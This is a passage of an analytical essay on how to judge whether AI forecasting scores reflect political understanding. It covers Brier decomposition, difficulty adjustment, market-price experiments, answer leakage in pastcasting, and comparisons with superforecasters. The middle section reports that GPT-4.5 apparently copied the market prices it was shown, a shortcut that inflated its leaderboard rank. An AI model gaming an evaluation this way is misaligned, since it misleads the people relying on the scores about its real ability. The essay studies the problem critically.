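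Warren Hatch of Good Judgment says that machines are "backward looking by definition" when data is sparse and conditions are changing. This is true of the simple statistical rules, and Hegre and colleagues say much the same of Drauz and Becker's entry, which cannot predict a change of trend. Statistical models also tend to miss the start of a conflict. Mittermaier and colleagues describe a grid square in Cameroon, near the Nigerian border, where their model put the chance of violence below 1% and a significant number of people then died. Hatch's claim is less obviously true of a language model that can read the terms of a ceasefire.

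Testing models only on surprises like these rewards any forecaster who raises the alarm every time. In the example of 100 questions, a forecaster who always says 90% gets an excellent 0.01 on the eight events that occurred, while the 8% rule gets 0.85. Over all 100 questions, the same forecaster gets a very poor 0.75. Mittermaier and colleagues do a similar test when they rank forecasts by country. Their models clearly beat the rules in country-years with violence, but the ranking puts the models at a disadvantage in country-years without it. In a fair test, the questions would be chosen by something known in advance, such as a ceasefire signed in the past month, and all of them would count whether or not the ceasefire held.

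## Splitting the score into calibration, discrimination and difficulty

A forecaster can beat a simple rule by judging better which events will happen, or by stating more suitable probabilities without knowing any more about the events. The Brier score combines both in a single number. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy published a way to separate them, which works as well for political forecasts as for weather forecasts.

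Murphy's method sorts a forecaster's answers into groups, so that all the 20% forecasts go together, all the 30% forecasts go together, and so on. It then compares the probability in each group with how often the events in that group happened:

Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + uncertainty.

Calibration error is the squared gap between a group's stated probability and its observed frequency, averaged over all forecasts. It is zero if the events in every group happen as often as forecast, such as 30% of the events given a 30% chance. Discrimination is the squared gap between a group's observed frequency and the frequency across all the questions, averaged in the same way. It is large when most events in the high-probability groups happen and most in the low-probability groups do not. Discrimination is subtracted because lower Brier scores are better. Uncertainty is *b*(1 −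 *b*), where *b* is the share of all the events that happened. It is the same for everyone who answers the same questions.

### Ten threats

Suppose a government makes ten threats in a year, such as closing a border or recalling an ambassador, and carries out two of them. Forecaster A gives each threat a 20% chance of being carried out. A's calibration error is zero, because the government carried out 20% of the threats. A's discrimination is also zero, because A gives all ten the same probability. A's Brier score therefore equals the uncertainty term, 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.160.

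Forecaster B gives 60% to four threats, including both real ones, and 30% to the other six.

| B's forecast | Threats | Carried out | Calibration error | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4 | 2 (50%) | 4 × (0.6 − 0.5)² = 0.04 | 4 × (0.5 − 0.2)² = 0.36 |
| 30% | 6 | 0 (0%) | 6 × (0.3 − 0)² = 0.54 | 6 × (0 − 0.2)² = 0.24 |
| Total, divided by 10 | | | 0.058 | 0.060 |

B's Brier score is 0.058 − 0.060 + 0.160 = 0.158. A and B score almost the same on the Brier Index, at 60.0 and 60.3. But a neighbouring government could use B's forecasts to prepare for four threats and ignore six, while A's forecasts give it no reason to prioritise any of them.

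Ten threats are too few to establish that B can tell which threats are real. Someone who picked four of them at random would include both real ones about 13% of the time. If B did as well over hundreds of threats, luck would be a much less likely explanation.

B loses almost as much through calibration error as it gains through discrimination, and a statistician could correct much of that error without knowing anything about the government. Alur and colleagues report that language models tend to hedge, answering perhaps 60% when the true chance is 85%. They correct this with Platt scaling, which uses a curve fitted to past results to move forecasts away from 50%. A simple version squares the odds. Squaring changes B's 60% from odds of 1.5 to 1 to odds of 2.25 to 1, or 69%, and B's 30% becomes about 16%. This improves B's Brier score to 0.129 and raises the index to 64.1.

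That gain of almost four points exceeds the 2.7-point gap between superforecasters and the best AI entries when Kučinskas and colleagues introduced the index. Yet B still ranks the ten threats in the same order. The correction also improves only forecasts that are too cautious. Squaring A's odds would worsen A's score from 0.160 to 0.180.

A habit of giving low probabilities can earn a model a good score if most of the events in the test don't happen. *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?* (2024) found that a model was more accurate with the simplest prompt than with prompts that told it to use forecasting techniques. Most of the events in the test did not happen, and the simplest prompt produced lower probabilities. The researchers also asked about the opposite of each event. The two probabilities should add up to 1, but they came to well below 1, so the model was giving low numbers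 whichever way the question was asked. The researchers concluded that the simplest prompt's accuracy came from this habit and not from forecasting skill. The model is old, but the same check would work on newer ones.

### Good calibration without knowledge

Calibration alone is even weaker evidence of political understanding than the Brier score. Paleka and colleagues' example of 100 cardinals shows why. The forecaster who gives every cardinal a 1% chance is perfectly calibrated, because exactly one of the 100 becomes pope. The better-informed forecaster gives five front-runners 10% each and looks badly calibrated when one of them wins, because that is 20% of the group.

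In Murphy's formula, the informed forecaster's discrimination is 0.0019, which more than offsets the calibration error of about 0.0005. The uniform forecaster has no discrimination.

In this example the poor calibration may not be a fault. Either one of the five front-runners becomes pope or none does, so the observed frequency can only be 20% or 0%. A forecast of 10% for each will look wrong after any single conclave, even if it is right on average over many. Calibration and accuracy have also diverged in real tests. On BTF-2, a benchmark of questions whose outcomes are already known, the best-calibrated AI agent was the least accurate.

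### Rare events and coin flips

Averaging Brier scores over a mixed set of questions can rank partial knowledge of uncertain events above perfect foresight of rare ones. Paleka and colleagues imagine a test with 50 questions that are coin flips and 50 about rare events with a 5% chance. One forecaster predicts the rare events perfectly but says 50% for every coin flip, and scores 0.125 overall. Another knows only the base rate of the rare events but lowers the average score on the coin flips from 0.25 to 0.15. The second forecaster ranks higher because their overall score is about 0.10, which is lower, and therefore better.

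A forecaster can improve its score much more on events with near-even odds than on rare events, because the uncertainty term is larger for them. Close elections have near-even odds, while coups, sudden resignations and broken alliances are rare. A model that could predict a coup would have an unusual grasp of the people involved, but the prediction would barely improve its average score.

A mixed set of questions can also make a forecaster's discrimination look better than it is. *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* (Merkle and Hartman, 2018) points out that decompositions like Murphy's generally suit repeated forecasts of the same kind of event, such as rain. Tournaments mix topics and time horizons. On the same 100 questions, a forecaster who says 50% to every coin flip and 5% to every rare event cannot tell one event from another within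 either half. But if the events happen at their expected rates, the formula applied to all 100 questions gives this forecaster a discrimination of 0.051, not far below B's 0.060 on the threats, entirely because the forecaster knows which type of event is more common.

ForecastBench mixes riot counts, share prices, sports and elections, so an overall measure of discrimination would reflect a lot of this knowledge about types. A fairer test of political understanding would measure discrimination within each type of question, such as coalition votes or ceasefire talks.

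### Scores on different questions

Comparing scores from different sets of questions is also misleading when their base rates differ. A model that scores 0.05 on coups with a base rate of 5% has done slightly worse than a forecaster who always says 5%, while one that scores 0.20 on close elections has clearly beaten a forecaster who always says 50%.

Such comparisons are harder when forecasters choose their own questions. *An IRT forecasting model* notes that a person's average Brier score can depend on which events they choose to forecast. Similarly, Bland (2026) notes in *Assessing forecast accuracy in the face of varying forecast difficulty* that forecasters may seem skilled because they took part in easy periods. Both papers propose estimating event difficulty along with forecaster skill. Prophet Arena's *How We Score & Rank LLMs in Prediction Markets* describes a score of this kind,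 which the benchmark reports alongside the Brier score.

On ForecastBench, GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters had no questions in common, so Bastani and colleagues compared them through other models whose questions overlapped with theirs. The benchmark adjusts for difficulty differently for dataset and market questions.

For dataset questions, ForecastBench uses a two-way fixed effects model, which treats each Brier score as the sum of a forecaster effect, a question effect and random error. If the same AI models do much worse on one question than on others, ForecastBench attributes the difference to the question and subtracts it from every forecaster's score on that question.

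For market questions on the Tournament leaderboard, the difficulty of a question is the squared error of the market price on the day forecasts are due. Suppose the market price implies a 20% chance that a minister will resign, and she does. The difficulty is (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64. A model that forecast 30% has a Brier score of 0.49, so its adjusted score is 0.49 − 0.64 = −0.15, which is negative because the model was more accurate than the market.

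The Forecasting Research Institute tested this method by simulation, which let researchers set each forecaster's skill and so know the correct ranking. According to Dominus, who summarises the institute's methodology addendum, the ranking by adjusted score had a correlation of 0.91 with the correct one, compared with 0.64 for the unadjusted Brier score. Two other methods that compare forecasters with a reference, the Peer Score and the Brier Skill Score, reached 0.81 and 0.78.

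These results are a good reason to prefer the adjusted score for ranking forecasters, but they do not show that it is fair on every set of real questions. Subtracting the market's error works perfectly only if a forecaster's advantage over the market is the same on easy and hard questions. Dominus found that when the market's error rises by one unit, the average forecaster's error rises by only about two thirds of a unit, so a model that happens to answer many hard questions gets a better adjusted score. Correcting for the superforecasters' mix of questions barely changed their adjusted market score, from −0.0173 to −0.0179.

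The adjustment also doesn't separate calibration from discrimination. Applying Platt scaling to a cautious model can improve its adjusted score, just as B's raw score improved.

### An index that fell while the forecasts stayed the same

Adjusted scores near zero are hard to read, so ForecastBench adds a constant before converting them to the Brier Index. For market questions, the constant is the average difficulty of all questions in the pool. This average changes as more questions resolve, so the published index does too.

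The 39 superforecasters made their forecasts once, in July 2024. On the 57 market questions that have resolved since, their Brier score was 0.0830 and the market's was 0.1003, which gives the difference of −0.0173. In April 2026, Good Judgment cited their index on market questions as 80.3. By August it was 75.6, although they had made no new forecasts and their adjusted score had not moved. Dominus traced the fall to the constant, which had risen by 36.9% in four months:

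| | Average difficulty | Adjusted score | Sum | Brier Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | 0.0561 | −0.0173 | 0.0388 | 80.3 |
| August 2026 | 0.0769 | −0.0173 | 0.0596 | 75.6 |

The explanation is convincing because Dominus calculated the August constant in two ways, from the published index and from the institute's own files on question difficulty, and got almost the same number.

The change does not affect rankings on a given day, because everyone's score includes the same constant. In August the best AI entry led the superforecasters on market questions by 76.6 to 75.6. With April's constant, the same adjusted scores would have given about 81.5 and 80.3. But a chart comparing April's index with August's could show a model getting worse when only the pool of questions had changed. Anyone who uses the index to track growing political ability should compare adjusted scores or recalculate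 all old values with the same constant.

### Bias, information and noise

Murphy's method describes a set of forecasts but does not explain where the errors come from, so it can't distinguish a forecaster who lacks knowledge from one who has it but applies it erratically. *Bias, Information, Noise* (2021), by Ville Satopää and colleagues, presents a model that can tell them apart. It builds on work such as *Partial Information Framework* (2015), which divided a forecast's deviation from the truth into bias and noise.

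Bias is a systematic tendency to give probabilities that are too high or too low. Information is the variation in forecasts that correlates with outcomes, and noise is the variation unrelated to them. If a language model reads the same report about a threatened border closure five times and answers 20%, 45%, 30%, 60% and 25%, the differences between these answers are noise. Averaging repeated answers reduces noise, but it cannot add information that none of the answers contained.

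The method assumes that hidden, normally distributed variables underlie both the forecasts and the outcomes. Unlike Murphy's terms, its estimates of the three components depend on this assumption.

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) applied the model to AI forecasts in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*. Satopää and Tetlock are co-authors, and the other three work at Lightning Rod Labs, whose software generated the questions. The team trained five versions of GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model whose weights anyone can download, on news questions that had already resolved. They rewarded each version with a different scoring rule and tested all five on 965 other questions. The table compares the untrained model with the versions trained on the Brier score and on the logarithmic score, which punishes confident mistakes more.

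| | Untrained | Trained on log score | Trained on Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.186 | 0.165 | 0.165 |
| Average gap between forecast and observed frequency | 0.110 | 0.043 | 0.057 |
| Pairs of events ranked correctly | 72.5% | 74.1% | 75.1% |
| Improvement from less bias | | 6.1% | 5.8% |
| Improvement from less noise | | 2.6% | 0.4% |
| Improvement from more information | | 1.3% | 3.7% |

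The "pairs" row measures discrimination. For pairs of one event that happened and one that didn't, it shows how often the model gave the higher probability to the one that happened. Guessing would get 50%. The last three rows are percentages of the untrained model's estimated Brier score.

Both trained versions improved by about 10% on these estimates, so a leaderboard would show them as equal. But information accounts for more than a third of the gain in the version trained on the Brier score and only about an eighth in the version trained on the log score.

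In all five versions, reduced bias contributed more to the improvement than added information did. This is probably because only 28.5% of the test events happened, and the trained models gave low probabilities much more often than the untrained one. Once a model learns that most possible events discussed in the news do not happen, its Brier score falls on every topic, even if it has learned nothing about any particular government.

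Most comparisons use only one training run per rule, so some differences could be due to chance in training. Turtel and colleagues repeated the log and Brier versions three times. The two versions' average Brier scores remained very close, with the log version now slightly ahead, and they ranked pairs equally well on average. The version trained on the Brier score still had more information, but also more bias and noise. The extra noise can hide the extra information when each forecast is scored separately.

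### Discrimination and knowledge of the actors

Of these components, discrimination among similar questions is the best evidence that a forecaster understands the actors. The closest equivalent in Satopää's model is the information component. A statistician can correct calibration or bias from a list of past forecasts and outcomes without reading the questions, but A could not have used such a correction to work out which of the ten threats to take seriously.

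However, a forecaster can discriminate well by reading the news. B may have picked out four threats because newspapers had reported troops moving towards the border. Turtel and colleagues, for example, asked a model whether a summit in December 2025 would confirm a new payment system between India and Russia that was ready for use and independent of the SWIFT banking network. They gave the model summaries of news articles with the question. According to one summary, its article mentioned no such system beyond existing pilot schemes. A model could give a low probability after reading that, without considering what either government wanted.

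All the versions of the model received the same summaries, so the gain in information did not come from finding more news. It could have come from understanding the political actors better or from learning how often similar events happen. Another question, dated 3 December 2025, asked whether Russia and Ukraine would sign a ceasefire before 1 March 2026. In the summaries, an American official said that only "minor details" remained, while Russia ruled out major concessions and demanded that Ukraine withdraw from more territory. A model might doubt the official because it understands what the Russian government wants and why it can wait. Or it might have learned from thousands of earlier questions that when officials call an agreement close, it usually isn't signed by the deadline.

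Either lesson would improve discrimination, but only the first involves social modelling. To tell which one a model had learned, researchers would need sets of negotiations in which officials sound equally hopeful and the deadlines are equally near, but the parties' aims differ. A model that had learned only to discount officials' optimism would give every negotiation in a set about the same chance.

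## Experiments that add or remove news and crowd forecasts

Researchers can test more directly why a model forecasts well by changing the information in its prompt. They can ask the model the same question twice, include the market price or recent news in only one of the two prompts, and compare the scores. If the model's accuracy comes from its own understanding of politicians, removing the price should reduce its accuracy only slightly. Removing the news should reduce it more, because the model can't reason about a recent event, such as a coalition quarrel, without information about it.

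### Hiding the market price

ForecastBench's organisers run their own models on market questions with and without the market price. They record the price when they put the questions together, so it is ten days old when forecasts are due. Dominus, a pseudonymous writer, compared 2,916 pairs of forecasts from 30 such runs. Seeing the price improved the score in 29 of the runs, with a median gain of about 16 points on the Brier Index. The median score was 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it.

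ForecastBench's adjusted score treats the market price on the due date as zero, and in August 2026 a zero corresponded to 72.26 on the index. Models are given an older price, which is slightly less accurate (a Brier score of 0.0843 instead of 0.0767 on 3,175 resolved questions), so a program that repeated it would have scored 70.93. The typical model would therefore have scored higher by repeating the price in its prompt than by adjusting it.

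Earlier ForecastBench results also show that the market price helps, but by much less. Karger and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.133 on 76 market questions without the price and 0.107 with it. On the index, its score rose from 63.5 to 67.3. On dataset questions, which have no market price, the same model scored 0.138 with either prompt.

Claude may have depended less on the price because it was new. The tested version dates from 20 June 2024, a month before the forecasts were due, so its knowledge of current events was fairly recent. It also had the best overall score of any model that didn't see the price, whereas Dominus's figures describe the median run. The 16-point gain is therefore a poor guide to how much any particular model depends on the crowd.

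The crowd forecast also makes a large difference to the scores in the chart that started this debate. In a copy from April 2026, TakeOverBench lists nine combinations of model and prompt both with and without the crowd forecast, and eight of them score higher with it. Without it, GPT-4.5 drops from 21% to 6%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 19% to 4%, and DeepSeek-R1 from 17% to 0%, the bottom of the site's scale. GPT-5, the leader, appears only with the crowd forecast, so the chart cannot show how much of its 23% for "political strategy" came from human forecasters.

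### Entries that beat the price

A model that sees the market price can still show its own knowledge by forecasting more accurately than the market. Dominus tested this for 527 entries that had at least 50 resolved market questions. If all 527 were exactly as accurate as the market, about 13 would look significantly better by chance. After a standard correction for multiple tests, 442 entries were significantly worse than the market and none were significantly better.

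An AI system from the company Cassi and the superforecasters' median forecast came closest. Their Brier scores were better than the market's by 0.022 and 0.017, and both would pass the test without the correction. Dominus argues that it is fair to take these two results seriously because other people had singled out both forecasters before the analysis. But Dominus also calculates that chance would produce about two such results among the 90 entries that were not clearly worse than the market.

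The test that identified the 442 used the market price on the due date, which was ten days newer than the price in the prompt. A program that repeated the price in the prompt could therefore be among the 442, so Dominus isn't quite right to describe them as worse than the price they were shown. Dominus makes a fairer comparison with the 273 entries on the published leaderboard. Of these, 204 scored no higher than 70.93, the score that repeating the shown price would get.

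Scoring below the price doesn't prove that a model has no knowledge of its own. Outside teams do not publish their prompts, so some entries may not have used the price. The same leaderboard score of 69 could be an impressive result from a model's own research, or it could come from a model that saw the price and made it less accurate by adjusting it.

The human survey also showed the market price for all 90 of its market questions, and one superforecaster wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right." This is a good answer to the complaint that the models had an unfair advantage over people, but it does not make the score a better measure of political understanding, because a person who agrees with a market is also relying on its traders' judgment. Paleka and colleagues note that human forecasters have an incentive to beat the crowd, and propose that benchmarks measure how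 far a system improves on it. Most entries on ForecastBench have not yet shown such an improvement.

### Resemblance and copying

Bastani and colleagues describe copying market prices as a shortcut that several models discovered. GPT-4.5's answers had the 0.994 correlation with the prices it saw, and typically differed from them by half a percentage point. In October 2025 it still led the leaderboard for market questions, although developers had released several newer models since its launch in February. A reader of that leaderboard might have concluded that GPT-4.5 understood world events better than the newer models, when it may only have copied prices more closely.

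GPT-4.5 had no access to news, so it could hardly have arrived at such similar numbers independently. The evidence against other entries is weaker. Dominus found that 77 of 531 sets of forecasts correlated above 0.95 with market prices, and that one anonymous entry among the top 30 was within half a point of the market on 67% of its questions. Good Judgment suspects that other teams fetch live prices just before they submit, but offers no evidence.

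A close match can also arise without copying. Many market questions are nearly settled, so someone who reads that a bill has died in committee will give it a 1% chance of passing, and so will the market. Dominus therefore describes the match only as a resemblance and makes no claim about its cause. Researchers could test for copying by showing a model a false price. If the market puts the chance of a coalition's collapse at 38% and the prompt gives it as 80%, a model that relies on its own judgement should move its forecast only part of the way towards 80%.

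Market overreactions can also help test independent judgement. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment recalls that when Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, futures prices shifted to imply that the US Federal Reserve would stop raising interest rates. Its superforecasters barely changed their forecasts, and they were right. Good Judgment argues that an AI system anchored to market prices would have shifted with them. Good Judgment chose this single example itself, but a large set of such cases would make a good test.

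Copying also cannot explain all of the models' progress. Bastani and colleagues estimated that the best models' Brier scores on market questions improved by 0.015 a year when they saw the market price and by 0.036 a year when they did not. Models without the price started with worse scores and had more room to improve, but their gains must have come from something other than copying, such as fresher knowledge, better calibration or a better understanding of events.

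### How a model gets its news

A language model has little information about events after its training data ends, so developers often attach a retrieval pipeline, a program that finds recent articles and puts them in the prompt. ForecastBench's first tests used one that Danny Halawi and colleagues built in 2024. In this pipeline, a language model reads the question and writes search queries for a news service, such as "coalition budget dispute" for a question about whether a government will fall. The model then discards irrelevant articles and summarises the rest, and the forecasting model receives the summaries with the question.

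In those tests, the news made forecasts slightly worse. Karger and colleagues compared models that saw the crowd forecast with and without news on the full set of 1,000 questions:

| Model | Brier score without news | Brier score with news |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.123 | 0.143 |
| GPT-4o | 0.128 | 0.137 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.134 | 0.139 |

Alur and colleagues argue that these results are not typical, for two reasons: the early pipelines searched badly, and the models already had the market price, which summarises much of the news. If the results were typical, news gathering could not explain much of the models' success. Alur and colleagues illustrate the second reason with a market on whether xAI would release its model Grok 4 before the end of 2025. On 27 June, Elon Musk announced a release just after 4 July, and the price jumped to between 95 and 99%, so a forecaster who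 saw the new price had little need to read the announcement.

### The AIA Forecaster with search switched off

Alur and colleagues tested both explanations on their own system, the AIA Forecaster. Ten AI agents research each question separately, choosing each new search based on what they have already found. A supervisor model looks for disagreements among the agents and runs more searches to resolve them. It changes the average forecast only when it is highly confident. Platt scaling then moves the result away from 50%. On the ForecastBench questions that people had also answered, the system scored 0.1076 and the superforecasters 0.1110, a difference too small to rule out chance.

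Several parts of the system contributed to this result. The table compares versions that differ in one respect:

| Change | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|
| Adding search | 0.1230 | 0.1140 |
| Averaging ten forecasts instead of using one | 0.1182 | 0.1140 |
| Applying Platt scaling | 0.1140 | 0.1076 |

Search gave the largest improvement, but Platt scaling improved accuracy by about 70% as much, even though it is a fixed formula that adds no information about any question. Averaging added no information either. Large parts of this system's accuracy therefore came from news gathering, better-adjusted probabilities and noise reduction, as the rival explanation predicts.

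To see how news and prices interact, Alur and colleagues ran the system on ForecastBench's 76 market questions with both, with each alone, and with neither. When they left the price out of the prompt, they also blocked the largest prediction markets' websites so that the agents could not look it up.

| | Price hidden | Price shown |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 0.116 | 0.103 |
| Search | 0.085 | 0.075 |

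The price alone scored 0.096. Without search, showing the price improved the score by 0.013, or about 42% of the improvement from adding search. This supports the view that a price partly replaces the news.

The best evidence for the models in this experiment comes from the system that could search but did not see the market price. It scored 0.085, better than the price itself, so it cannot have merely repeated the crowd's forecast. It might still have picked up the crowd's opinion indirectly, since news articles often quote polls and betting odds. With only 76 questions, its lead over the market could also be partly luck.

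The AIA Forecaster did worse than the market on a harder test with more political content. Alur and colleagues used 322 markets on politics, economics and technology, left out sports and weather, and asked about each market on five dates. The market scored 0.111 and the AIA Forecaster 0.126, where lower is better. A weighted average of the two scored 0.106, with about a third of the weight on the AIA Forecaster, so its forecasts added something useful to the market price. The improvement could come from insight into the people involved, from an article that traders had missed, or simply from averaging two imperfect forecasts.

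### Live questions without news

The starkest result comes from questions whose outcomes were not yet known. Each night from 15 to 21 August 2025, Alur and colleagues ran the system on 250 open markets, with and without search, and hid the market prices from it in both cases. By 26 August, 64 of the markets had closed. On these, the system scored 0.100 with search and 0.361 without it, while the market price scored 0.111 (lower is better). The system's lead over the market could easily be due to chance, but the gap between its scores with and without search is very large.

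Without search, the system did far worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by answering 50% to every question. The likely cause is out-of-date knowledge. Alur and colleagues note that, according to OpenAI, o3's training data ends on 31 May 2024. A model with that cutoff would be seven weeks out of date on the ForecastBench questions of July 2024, where the system scored 0.116 without search, but more than fourteen months out of date in August 2025. If Platt scaling was also switched on, it would have made the score worse, because it pushes forecasts on the wrong side of 50% further in the wrong direction.

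These scores match what the rival explanation predicts for a model without news or prices. Whatever the models had learned about how politicians behave did not make up for the missing year of news, though a human expert cut off from the news for that long would do badly too. The experiment shows that accuracy on such questions requires current news, but it does not show that news alone is enough.

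### How answers leak into tests on past events

Live tests are slow, so researchers often use pastcasting, which tests a model on questions that have already been settled while limiting it to information from before the outcome. The AIA Forecaster's results on ForecastBench and on the 322 markets come from pastcasting. If information about the outcome reaches the model anyway, search will look more useful than it is, and the system will seem to predict events it has read about.

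A search engine's date filter can let through pages that contain later information. Paleka and colleagues searched for Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese organisation that won the Nobel Peace Prize in October 2024, and asked only for pages from before October. One result was dated January but mentioned the prize. Website owners update pages without changing the date, and an old article may appear beside new headlines. Deleting every page that reveals the outcome doesn't fully solve the problem, because such a page might have contained a wrong prediction before its update that would have misled the forecaster. Deleting it would then make the task easier than it was at the time.

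Search rankings can reveal later events even when every page is correctly dated, because a modern search engine's rankings are shaped by those events. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results limited to before December 2018, the Wuhan Institute of Virology featured prominently, although few people outside China had heard of it before the pandemic. In a political test, a search for possible party leaders might put the eventual winner at the top. A filter that checks pages one by one would miss this, because no single page would reveal the outcome.

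The choice of questions can also leak answers. Suppose someone in 2025 tests a model on whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. She would have reached that age in 2026, so if the answer is already known in 2025, it must be no. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in Halawi's dataset and at least 10% in another had resolved early in this way.

Questions written from news articles have a different flaw, because their wording can give the answer away. Paleka and colleagues trained a small language model from 2021 on one such dataset and gave it no articles. It got up to 80% of the four-choice questions right, compared with 25% for guessing. On yes-or-no questions, where guessing would get 50%, it got only 55% right on Metaculus and 59% on Manifold. The model could not have known about the events, so on the news dataset it must have learned patterns in how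 the questions were written.

Finally, a model's training data may include events after its official cutoff. GPT-4o normally gives its cutoff as October 2023 and responds that it has no information on when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping that year. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date, 15 November. This suggests that its training data covered the meeting but doesn't prove it, because newspapers were already discussing a November meeting in October and the day may have been a lucky guess. Using only events after the model's release is safer, but it leaves fewer questions, most of them about the near future.

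Removing the market price from the prompt doesn't remove human forecasts from the training data. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a Manifold question about whether AI would win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. People had been betting on it and explaining their reasons in the comments since May 2023. A model trained on those comments could repeat the crowd's opinion even with no price in the prompt.

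Alur and colleagues had a language model flag search results that seemed to leak information from after the forecast date. They checked 502 results by hand and estimated that about 1.65% of all results contained a leak. Removing all flagged results raised their system's Brier score only from 0.1159 to 0.1161. In a stricter test, they set the forecast to 50% on every question with at least five flagged results, and the score rose only to 0.1166.

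These checks are more reassuring about obvious leaks than subtle ones. In the sample that Alur and colleagues checked by hand, the language model caught 16 leaks and missed 9, so removing flagged results would leave many leaks in place. Even a small share of leaked results can affect many questions. If ten agents each read five results for a question, and leaks were spread at random, 56% of questions would have at least one leak. Real leaks probably cluster on a few questions, which would make that percentage much smaller. The live test is better evidence that leakage does not explain all of the benefit of search, because its questions had no answers to leak.

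Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes start-ups that save snapshots of data and later rerun old questions on them to see how a change in instructions or information would have altered the forecast. A snapshot saved at the time cannot contain later updates, but this does not help if the model has since been trained on data that reveals the outcome.

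### Choosing what to read

A good researcher has to know what to look for, so gathering news takes more insight than the rival explanation assumes. Someone who wonders whether a coalition will survive and looks up the date of the junior partner's party congress already has a theory of what might break the coalition. Some of the benefit of search might therefore reflect social modelling.

Alur and colleagues' comparison of search methods gives a rough idea of how much the choice of queries matters. They used two search services, each with both fixed search, where the model wrote three queries at the start, and adaptive search, where it could ask follow-up questions after reading the results.

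| Search service | Fixed queries | Adaptive queries |
|---|---|---|
| Service B | 0.1217 | 0.1182 |
| Service A | 0.1174 | 0.1140 |

Without search, the score was 0.1230. Letting the model choose its next query improved the score by about 0.0035 with either service. Switching from service B to service A improved it slightly more, by about 0.0042, whichever way the model searched.

The follow-up queries may also have little to do with anyone's motives. Alur and colleagues say that the supervisor's useful searches often look up a base rate or check one of the agents' claims. Any careful research assistant does this, not just a strategist. Researchers could learn more by sorting the queries by type and removing each type in turn. If searches about a party leader's rivals and obligations improved forecasts more than searches for past frequencies did, that would be evidence of social modelling.

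Some of the advantage comes from the information developers provide. Hindustan Times reports that the British start-up Mantic gives its system paywalled specialist datasets, and that Preseen is trying to score pundits' track records to decide which of them its system should consult. According to Telling the Future, agents still cannot read some web pages that people can, and their forecasts should improve once they can. If so, better access to documents could raise a model's score without improving its understanding of politicians.

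A model's accuracy also depends on how it uses the news. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) found that models given the same news articles forecast worse when the prompt asked for a narrative. But changing the prompt style is a crude way to vary judgement, and the result doesn't show that the better forecasts involved more thought about the people in the news. Comparing different models on identical articles is more informative. SocietyBench does this with its timelines, and BTF-2 also separates research from judgement.

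## Comparisons with superforecasters, tournaments and trading

Contests on open questions don't control what each forecaster reads, but they compare models with skilled people and with markets where traders risk their own money.

### The claim of parity on ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute announced in July 2026 that AI systems had probably matched superforecasters. The highest-ranked system, made by the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into sub-questions, searches for current information and discards old or irrelevant results. Several language models then make forecasts, and another model analyses their reasoning to produce the final probability. The system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions, which the institute considers significant because such questions often require judgement about one-off events.

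The claim of parity rests on a failure to find a statistically significant difference. The institute's test gave Cassi a p-value of 0.41, meaning that if Cassi and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least as large in the same direction 41% of the time. The p-values for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. Researchers usually require a value below 0.05 to call a difference statistically significant, but a test with too few questions can miss a real difference.

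Dominus's estimates for market questions show how uncertain the comparison between Cassi and the superforecasters is. Cassi's Brier score was better than the market's by between 0.006 and 0.040, and the superforecasters' was better by between 0.002 and 0.035, so either could be clearly ahead of the other. The institute says its overlapping intervals are more consistent with parity than with a victory for AI.

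The superforecasters' answers also date from July 2024 and concern different questions from Cassi's, so the institute relies on its difficulty adjustment to compare the two. The institute acknowledges that this comparison becomes less reliable over time.

Good Judgment objects that the institute compared AI systems that keep improving with old results from people who worked largely alone, without the teamwork that improved accuracy in the Good Judgment Project. Good Judgment has a business reason to defend human forecasters, but the institute also lists the age of the baseline as a caveat.

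The institute plans to collect new superforecaster forecasts in autumn 2026. This would remove the two-year gap, but the comparison would still leave out the benefit of teamwork if the superforecasters again worked alone.

### Professionals and bots on the same questions

Good Judgment also pointed out that Metaculus's professional forecasters had beaten AI systems in every quarterly contest "by a large margin". Later results have weakened that argument. In these contests, a team of ten professionals and a team of ten bots answer the same questions, and Metaculus hides the professionals' forecasts so that the bots can't copy them. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bot team's average score against the professionals, where zero means that the teams did equally well:

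| Season | Bot team's score per question | Statistically significant win for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

This is better evidence of near-parity than the ForecastBench comparison, because both teams faced the same questions. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot in the summer contest, down from nine in the spring.

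The bots' strengths in the spring contest fit the rival explanation slightly better than the social-modelling one. Metaculus reports that the bot team beat the professionals by 3.47 points per question on numeric questions, but lost by 2.51 on yes-or-no questions and by 5.02 on multiple-choice questions. A typical numeric question was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. But there were only 21 continuous numeric questions and 9 multiple-choice ones, and Metaculus warns against putting much weight on the differences.

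A model that ties with superforecasters may still not understand politics as well as they do. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* quotes the researchers Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who think trained people are already close to the limit of what anyone can predict about geopolitics. If they are right, a model that reads more and a person who judges people better could both reach that limit and get the same score.

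### The Metaculus Cup

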